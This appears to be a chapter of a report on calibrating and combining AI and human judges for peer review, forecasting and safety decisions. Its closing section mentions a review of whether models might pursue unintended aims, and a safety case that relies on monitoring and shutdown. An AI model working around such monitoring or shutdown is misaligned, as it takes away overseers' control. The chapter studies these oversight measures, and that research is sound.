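The simplest way to get an AI model's confidence is to ask for it, in words or as a number. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, point out that the stated confidence reflects whatever the model learned to associate with the word "confidence" in training, which may have little to do with how often it is right. Researchers know little about how models produce these numbers. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), they could come from a real evaluation of the answer or just from how fluently the model wrote it.

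Confidence can also be measured from token probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability before choosing one. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no", the probability of the chosen token is a natural measure of confidence, and earlier research found it well calibrated for questions like this.

Token probabilities are a poor measure of a model's confidence in a whole review. Akella and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote reviews of about 3,200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.22 per token. The probability of an entire review is then about 1 in 10<sup>307</sup>, so people usually average over the tokens instead, which gives about 80% here. But this average measures how predictable the wording is. The model wrote very typical reviews, but its ratings differed from the human ratings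 by nearly two points out of ten.

Token probabilities can mislead even when the model only has to give a verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and that they rise above 0.999 when the model has to answer in a structured format. In three small Qwen3.5 models, they tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones (AUC 0.32 to 0.49). *VERDI* instead calculates confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example from whether the judge's individual checks support its verdict. This method reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

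The chair can also run the model several times and see how often it gives the same answer. This measures stability, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had four models predict whether cancer trials would be completed. Forecasts typically varied by only about two percentage points between runs, but for 21% of trials DeepSeek's answers jumped between 0 and 100. A chair who ran DeepSeek only once on one of those trials would have seen total certainty, whether the answer was 0 or 100.

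Rewording the prompt is a harder test of stability. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) had five models rate papers under a longer and a shorter set of instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-5's two sets of ratings agreed at 0.76 for ICLR papers and 0.47 for NeurIPS papers. Agreement for the other four models was near or below zero, so their ratings depended more on the instructions than on the paper.

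*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. The chair therefore has to test the measure that will determine the weights. Most comparisons with human reviewers use stated confidence, because human reviewers report it on conference forms.

### AI confidence and human confidence

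Żurawicki and colleagues collected 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. The models were GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.5-9B and OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews. Every model's average self-reported confidence was higher than the human median under every prompt. The gap ranged from 0.04 points for GPT-5 to 1.15 for Qwen, both with the shorter instructions.

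| Confidence | People | DeepSeek-V3, longer | GPT-5, longer | GPT-5, shorter | Qwen3.5-9B, longer | Qwen3.5-9B, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 8.8% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 27.2% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 72.8% | 61.4% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 12.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% | 77.4% |

Żurawicki and colleagues call the model overconfident for reporting higher confidence than people do, but that is correct only if the model isn't correspondingly more accurate. The lack of variation in its confidence is a clearer problem. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 is wrong about 38% of papers, including every paper on which it reports a confidence below 4. Its confidence would still have an AUC of only 0.51 for predicting whether it is right. Weighting by a number that hardly changes gives the model a nearly fixed weight, set by the confidence level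 it usually reports.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a wider set of 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. On 898 papers, most models' confidence was 0.3 to 0.8 points above the human average, and two Qwen models exceeded it by more than a point. The models' ratings varied much more than their confidence. Llama rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower. Even models that rated papers more strictly than people did could be more confident, so correcting a model's leniency won't correct its confidence.

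Akella and colleagues tested whether confidence tracks error by giving nine open-weight models the full text of papers from a collection of about 28,000 and comparing each rating with the median human rating. The models reported confidence of roughly 8 to 9 out of 10 whether their ratings were within a point of the human median or several points too high. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did no better. Akella and colleagues judged this mainly from plots, but the confidence scores varied so little that they could hardly have tracked error.

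Five of the models also reviewed papers from the abstract alone. Reading the full text seems to have made them more confident but not much more accurate. Their confidence ranged from about 0.5 to 1 with only the abstract, and from 0.7 to 1 with the full text. Four of them were slightly more accurate with the full text, but Llama 3.3 70B's average error rose from 2.8 points to 3.4.

The models' scores were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 points on papers rated 7 or higher. A program that gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern, so the small errors on strong papers don't show that the models judge them well. When Akella and colleagues told two of the models to score more carefully and reason for longer, average error fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points for one and from 2.8 to 1.8 for the other. But the two models agreed with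 people no more than before about which papers were better.

Newer models are better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rate 300 papers using ICLR 2026's reviewer instructions. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers a median of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, while Gemini's medians were 6 and 8. None of the models' ratings separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. The human ratings did, but they had an advantage because the conference used them to make that choice. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also asked the models for their confidence on ICLR's five-point scale, but reported no results for it.

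AI judges have also rarely given ideas low ratings. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research then rated the hypotheses on the same nine-point scale. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

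Asking the model to choose between two hypotheses helps a little, because it can't call both good. AI judges asked this way agreed with the scientists on 53% to 61% of pairs, but equivalent rewordings of the question changed their choices. As a rough comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two human conference reviewers agree on 61% of pairs of papers, though the reviewers were judging different material.

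### Why matching human ratings is a weak standard

In *PRAIB*, GPT-5 agreed with ICLR reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.36 compared with 0.34), but both figures are low. An AI model that copies human ratings will also copy the mistakes that people share. It could also learn what highly rated papers look like without learning to check whether they are right.

Something like this seems to have happened in SCORE, the replication programme described earlier. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three automated systems to predict how human experts would judge published claims. The systems reproduced the overall distribution of their judgments moderately well, but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Human forecasters in the same programme had some success at this.

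A model that disagrees with human reviewers may still be right. In Akella and colleagues' data, gpt-oss-120b's ratings correlated at 0.21 with citations five years later, compared with 0.14 for the human ratings. Measuring only the model's agreement with reviewers would not have shown this advantage. But citations are a rough standard, and the model may just rate fashionable topics higher.

### Tests with known outcomes

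Planted errors provide a better standard. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors, such as an abstract that contradicted the results table, in 55 ICLR 2026 papers. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of them. A one-sentence instruction to check claims against the results and figures raised this to 22.2%. Showing the models the figures raised their ratings and worsened their error detection. On the original papers, the models' average scores were 7.0 to 8.1 for every group, including clear rejections, which people scored at 3.4.

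We can't infer much about the best current systems from these percentages. The best system in Litvak's test, described earlier, caught 71 of 100 planted errors, although the papers and errors were different. Alharbi reports no confidence figures, so we can't tell whether the models were less confident about papers whose errors they missed.

In the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, teams used language models, AI agents or any other automated method to forecast whether claims would replicate. In the first round, the Center for Open Science gave ten teams hundreds of earlier replication outcomes to learn from and 132 new claims to score, and no team beat a Brier score of 0.25. In the second round, with the first round's outcomes added to the training data, nearly all the models beat 0.25, and median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

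The second-round forecasts were still too extreme. Claims with forecasts below 0.3 replicated more often than predicted, and claims with forecasts above 0.9 replicated less often. Recalibration could fix both problems. The Center for Open Science wants models that consistently score below 0.20 before it treats automated forecasts as a viable way to evaluate research.

Calibration worsened in the third round, perhaps partly because teams expected too many claims to replicate. But this can explain only a small part of the worst Brier scores, since making every forecast ten percentage points too high adds just 0.01 to the score. Overconfidence about individual claims probably contributed more, because the Center for Open Science found that the claims rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted.

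Strong recent models can also give useful rankings but poor probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models the results of related biology experiments and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25. Their probabilities were too low, and all four models in the cancer-trial study also underestimated how many trials would be completed. AI reviewers' ratings, however, are usually too high, so a chair can't apply a standard correction, such as subtracting a point from every AI rating.

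Training on known outcomes can also improve the rankings. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller model on 32,000 hypotheses from each of three areas of biology, which brought its Brier score to 0.177 and its AUC to 0.82. When they left one area out of training, the model's calibration carried over to that area, but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gain in predicting which research ideas will succeed, with the Brier score falling from about 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.21.

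### Recalibrating one model

Most chairs can't train a model, but they can correct its stated confidence:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with known outcomes and have the model review them with the prompt it will use later.
2. Group the cases by stated confidence, merging any groups that are too small.
3. Replace each stated confidence with the share of cases in its group that the model got right.
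4. Repeat the test when the model changes.

AI models, unlike human reviewers, can review that many test papers. But they may remember outcomes that were in their training data, so Alharbi chose papers submitted after that data ended.

Suppose a chair tests a model on 250 papers, and the model has to call each one sound or unsound. It reports a confidence of 5 out of 5 on 200 of them and is right about 124, or 62%. By the formula for votes, its weight is:

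$$\log\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$$

If the chair had taken "absolutely certain" to mean 99%, the model's weight would have been 4.6, enough to outvote five human reviewers who are each right 70% of the time and have a weight of 0.85 each. The model's corrected weight is less than 0.85.

On the other 50 papers, the model reports a 4 or lower and is right on 28, or 56%. The 95% intervals are roughly 55% to 69% when it reports a 5 and 42% to 70% when it reports a 4 or lower, so the test doesn't show that the model is more accurate when it reports a 5. The chair might as well use the overall success rate of 61% for every paper.

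The single weight of 0.49 also assumes that the model is equally good at recognising sound and unsound papers. This is unlikely if it rarely rejects anything. Suppose the 200 papers were half sound and half unsound:

| Model's verdict | 100 sound papers | 100 unsound papers | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 92 | 68 | 92/68 = 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Unsound | 8 | 32 | 32/8 = 4 | 1.39 |

The model is still right 62% of the time, but its rejections should get more than four times the weight of its approvals. Using separate weights also avoids relying on overall accuracy, which can be misleading. If 80% of the papers were sound, this model's accuracy would rise to 80%, but calling every paper sound would be just as accurate.

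When the model gives probabilities, the chair can use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the known outcomes:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A value of $b$ below 1 makes extreme forecasts more moderate, and $a$ moves all forecasts up or down. Fitting $a$ and $b$ takes fewer cases than estimating a success rate for every group. In the cancer-trial study, DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of trials, and Platt scaling improved its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148. Answers of 0 and 100 have infinite log-odds, so a chair has to cap them first, for example at 1% and 99%. If $b$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order. Accordingly, Igoe and colleagues found that it fixed most of the miscalibration but none of the ranking errors.

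A new prompt also requires a new test, since changing the instructions in *PRAIB* more than doubled the share of 5s that Qwen gave. The third round of the Challenge suggests that a new kind of paper requires one too. At 33 cents a review, rerunning 250 test papers costs about $80. Finding papers with known outcomes is much harder, and the chair should keep the answers private so that the next model can't learn them in training.

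## Combining several AI judges with one another and with people

A chair can have nine AI models review a paper for about $3, at 33 cents a review. A majority vote of nine judges should be far more reliable than one judge's opinion only if the judges make different mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose $k$ judges' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error variance of their average is:

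$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

An average of $m$ independent judges would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges who would be as accurate as the panel:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of votes is $k$ if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Its formula is the same as for Kahn's extremizing factor, so it has the same upper limit of $1/\rho$.

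Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so:

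$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

Five of the judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. The other tasks gave similar results.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
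| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time on the first set. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a chair needs known answers to identify the best judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second.

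Kohli's standard of correctness may exaggerate the problem. All nine models disagreed with the crowd on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and the crowd may have been wrong on some of them. The standard also makes people look better than they are, because a mistake that most of them make counts as correct. By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But the chatbot task had fixed answers, and the nine models were still worth only two votes there, so the standard can't be the main explanation.

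Combining models from different developers barely lowered the correlation between them. Two models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Newer models may differ more, and none of these tasks involved reviewing papers, so a chair should measure the correlation for the panel they plan to use. Kohli's estimates of the correlation stabilized after about 200 items.

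### Why better weights don't help much

The first section described a reviewer's score as the paper's quality, plus a shared error, plus the reviewer's own error. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted average is:

$$\sum_i w_i r_i = q + s + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

Good weights shrink the last term, but the shared error $s$ stays the same whatever the weights are.

In Kohli's tests, weighting the judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers raised the panel's accuracy on the first set from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement lowered it to 70.7%. That method did best on the explanation task, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges. Weights designed to offset the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on the chatbot task but did worse than a simple majority vote on the explanation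 task.

Shared errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that an answer is right. The nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs in the first set, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A chair can reasonably treat disagreement as a sign that a paper is hard to judge, but shouldn't treat unanimity as near-proof that the judges are right.

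The chair can apply this correction when adding AI votes to human ones. In the previous section, a model that was right 62% of the time had a weight of 0.49. Nine such models would together weigh 4.4, enough to outvote five people who are each right 70% of the time. If the models' errors are as correlated as Kohli's, the chair should divide their total by about 4.1. That reduces it to 1.07, so two of the five people, with a combined weight of 1.70, can outvote all nine models. The people's errors are probably correlated too, so the chair should also reduce their total somewhat.

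### Preference for a model's own family

The choice of judges can also favour some authors over others, which matters when AI has helped to write the papers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) took answers to 194 prompts from four open-weight model families. A judge from each family compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, in both orders.

To measure favouritism, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Comparing how one judge treated different families' answers would be misleading, because the answers differed in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the best. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers, which were the weakest, no extra support.

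| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |

The judges still preferred answers from their own model family after an adjustment for which answers people preferred. This may be partly because those answers were more familiar to them. A judge typically gave each token of its own family's answers a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Accounting for this difference shrank the estimated preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

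Changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the results compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, because a judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. A chair who asks for comparisons should therefore always run both orders.

These are small, old models, but the strongest recent ones may have a similar bias. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks taken from Epoch's research. A chair should therefore avoid using a model to review a paper that the model helped write.

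### Consistent committees

AI judges can agree with one another more than human committees do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, had four models (o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) compare pairs of conference papers. They turned each model's choices into a ranking and accepted the top quarter. Many pairs of models disagreed on fewer papers than the human committees at NeurIPS, which disagreed on about a quarter. Models from the same company agreed with each other the most.

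Consistency between runs of a model, like agreement between reviewers, doesn't measure the shared error $s$, which could be a bias toward fluent writing in every run. A program that accepted the longest quarter of the papers would make the same decisions every time. Consistency is therefore not enough to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that AI gives a more reliable signal of quality than human review.

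Some pairs of models from different companies disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the rate expected if each model accepted a quarter of them at random. This would be very unlikely if both rankings tracked quality even moderately well, so at least one of them probably tracked something else. The study has some evidence of validity, because the conference had more often accepted the papers that the AI ranked higher, but acceptance is the weakest of the standards described in the first section.

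### Remedies for unreliable and biased panels

One remedy is to learn which judges are erratic. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method for a jury of language models that compare items in pairs. It gives each item $i$ a quality $s_i$ and each judge $k$ a noise level $\sigma_k$, and assumes that the judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

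If two items differ in quality by 2, a judge with a noise level of 1 prefers the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a noise level of 4 prefers it 62% of the time. The method finds the qualities and noise levels that best fit all the judges' answers, without human labels. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of qualities fits its answers, so the method gives it a high noise level and less weight.

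Qian and colleagues found that this method consistently beat plain averaging on standard tests of judging generated text. It also beat adjusting each judge's probabilities with human labels. However, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, so it would look very reliable. The method should therefore help with erratic judges, but not with a bias that most of the panel shares.

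Another remedy is to check the claims that the panel accepts. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) first tests a panel on claims known to be false. In one test, three small models judged factual claims from memory, and the false claims each had a number changed. The judges tended to miss the same false claims, with a correlation of 0.40. When the test shows shared errors like these, *JuryProbe* sends every claim that the majority accepts back to the same judges, this time with a trusted reference.

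| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judgments per 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 900 |

When the false claims had a changed name instead, JuryProbe reduced false acceptances from 11.9% to zero. It catches false claims that all three judges accepted, which checking only disagreements can't do, but it never rechecks true claims that the panel rejected.

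The gain comes entirely from the references, since the test only determines whether to use them. Good references are also hard to find. Zhou and Lin tried a crude keyword search on a set of scientific claims, and it found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false ones. False acceptances fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptances of true claims also fell, from 60% to around 30%.

References made the judges worse at spotting claims that contradicted themselves. The judges accepted 13.8% of these claims with a reference and 1.3% without one, presumably because they compared the claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction. A chair could use a research paper's data and code as the reference, but would still need to ask separately whether the paper contradicts itself.

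The third remedy is to look for shared bias directly. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) change a feature of an item that shouldn't affect its score, such as formatting or length, and have the same judges score both versions. They prove that, in a simple model, the original scores alone aren't enough to tell which shared pattern is quality and which is bias, however many items the judges score. The paired versions help because quality stays the same while the irrelevant feature changes.

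Suppose padding an answer adds 2 points to judge A's score and 0.5 to judge B's. A plain average rises by 1.25. Weights of −1/3 for A and 4/3 for B cancel the effect, because −1/3 × 2 + 4/3 × 0.5 = 0. But these weights also give the judges' individual errors 3.8 times the variance they have in a plain average. VoirDire looks for a compromise that reduces the bias while still separating the items. If padding added the same amount to both scores, no weights that add up to 1 could remove it.

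Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small models. Compared with the best existing method on each dataset, it reduced the average error in scores by 7.4% and raised accuracy on yes-or-no and preference questions by 2.2 points. The largest gains were 26.8% and 5.3 points. On Review-5K, a dataset of paper reviews, the average error was 2.48 for a plain average, 1.96 for the best earlier method and 1.86 for VoirDire.

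The correct scores on Review-5K are presumably human ratings, so this result may only mean that the panel imitates reviewers better. The method also needs some known answers to choose its settings, and someone has to think of the irrelevant features first. If every judge overlooks test questions that leaked into the training data, reformatting the papers won't reveal it.

### Markets with people and algorithms

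A panel can also combine AI with people, who may make different mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which algorithms and 97 researchers bet on whether 30 published claims would replicate. The markets ran in April 2023, before the replication results were public. The algorithms, which were not language models, had learned from 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it appeared.

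Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets generally matched or beat the alternatives. The prices they report support a weaker conclusion. If we treat the final prices as probabilities, the Brier scores are:

| Market | 15 claims with all three markets | All 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.244 | Not run |
| People and algorithms | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| Algorithms only | 0.262 | 0.249 |

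None of these scores is much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and people did best where all three can be compared. The algorithms gave every claim a probability between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that all 30 would replicate, but only 17 did. Their forecasts roughly reflected how often claims replicate but gave almost no information about which ones would, so they had little to add.

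Fifteen claims are too few to show that the algorithms made the human forecasts worse. The score for people alone may also understate their accuracy. For one sociology claim, the paper reports a market price of 0.23 but lists the market's prediction as "replicated". If the price was really 0.77, the score for people alone would be 0.208.

### AI forecasters and the best people

AI has improved a lot since those markets ran. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

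Wilson reports a more recent comparison, the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the teams' probabilities for what happened, so the professionals gave the actual outcomes only about 0.3% more probability. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams was 20 points.

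de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also describes a change of mind. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both. They finished first and second, as AFP reported in October.

A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while a team of the ten best almost matched them. The larger team probably did worse partly because weak bots outnumbered good ones. This differs from Kohli's result, where extra judges mostly repeated the others' mistakes.

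A forecaster can also be accurate without adding any information. On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters see the price from a prediction market, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The Institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Averaging a copied forecast with the market price would add nothing, however accurate the forecast was. The superforecasters saw the price too, so this problem isn't limited to AI.

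AI's success at forecasting may not carry over to judging research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that we still need to learn how far this extends to other kinds, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election. Whether a paper's evidence supports its claim is also a nontraditional question.

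### How an AI judge earns weight

Suppose a human panel's rating has a typical error of $\sigma_h$, an AI judge's has a typical error of $\sigma_a$, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The AI weight that minimises the error variance of the combined rating is:

$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_h^2 - \rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_a}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_a}$$

The people get the rest of the weight. If the human panel's typical error is 1 point and the AI's is 1.25, the human rating alone has an error variance of 1. Adding the AI gives:

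| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the AI | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The AI is equally accurate in all three rows, but its value ranges from large to zero. It should get positive weight only if the correlation is below $\sigma_h/\sigma_a$, which is 0.8 here. At a correlation of 0.8, giving it equal weight makes the rating worse than the people's alone.

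A less accurate AI judge can improve the combined judgment more than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with people's. An AI judge with the same typical error as the people and a correlation of 0.8 with them would reduce the error variance only to 0.90. The less accurate AI in the table reduces it further at a correlation of 0.4. Likewise, when the AI is more accurate than the people, their judgments still deserve some weight if their errors differ enough from the AI's.

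The correlation has to be calculated from the judges' errors, not their ratings. Two perfect judges would always agree despite having no errors to share, and two judges who disagree may be making different mistakes or just more of them. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5's modest agreement with ICLR reviewers in the previous section how much it would add to a human panel.

Planting errors in papers would directly measure how much is gained by combining human reviewers with an AI judge. Suppose the reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors and the AI catches 40%. If they catch errors independently of each other, together they find 58%. If the AI catches everything the reviewers catch, together they find only 40%, so the reviewers add nothing. If they never catch the same error, they find 70%.

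## Judging a contested safety claim

A panel that judges whether an AI system is safe to release usually doesn't know the right answer and may never find out, unlike an organiser who tests reviewers by planting errors in papers. If the developer releases the system and nothing terrible happens, the system may have been safe, or the people who could have misused it may not have tried. If the developer holds it back, nobody learns what it would have done.

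There are also few people to ask. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and recruited nine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 experts that even fewer people understand both a field like cybersecurity and the development of AI. Many of those people work for an AI developer or for an organisation with a stake in the decision. An engineer who helped build a safeguard may know more about it than anyone else on the panel, and also have the most to lose if the panel finds it weak. The engineer could sound confident because of that knowledge or because of that stake.

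The developer also controls much of the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. METR had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of that assessment.

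Finally, the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Suppose wrongly approving a system costs $A$ and wrongly refusing it costs $R$. If the system is safe with probability $p$, approval has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$ and refusal has an expected cost of $pR$. Approval is the better choice when:

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

An acceptance threshold of 0.75 implies that a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong refusal. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.99, and a panel whose members all say 0.95 should refuse approval no matter how the chair weights their judgments. The chair should therefore set the threshold before choosing the weights.

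### Splitting the claim into parts

"The model is safe" is too broad for anyone to judge well in one go. A safety case breaks such a claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Developers can't test a model's ability to carry out types of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer in this example promises to spot any new type and take the model offline within seven days. This promise depends on three claims:

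1. Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the safety case no longer holds.

Four further claims state that the evidence really supports each of these three, and that the three together are enough. If all seven parts have to hold and they are independent, the panel can multiply its confidence in them:

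$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7$$

To be 95% confident overall, the panel needs to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven parts, because $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. If it is only 95% confident in each, its overall confidence is about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and a full safety case has many more parts. Such high confidence would also be hard to check. An expert who is well calibrated at 99.3% is wrong about one claim in 143, so the chair would need hundreds of claims with known outcomes to tell this expert from one who is right 98% of the time.

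Parts of a claim are independent if learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability that the others do. That is unlikely here. Barrett and colleagues point out that one team and one budget might cover monitoring, revision and shutdown. A team that does one of these well would probably do the others well too, which makes the chance that every part holds higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

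Even if we know nothing about how the parts are related, we can put limits on the answer. The chance that they all hold can't be higher than the confidence in the weakest part, and it can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the doubts. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption behind this lower limit too, but the limit doesn't need it.)

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Lower limit | If independent | Upper limit |
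|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

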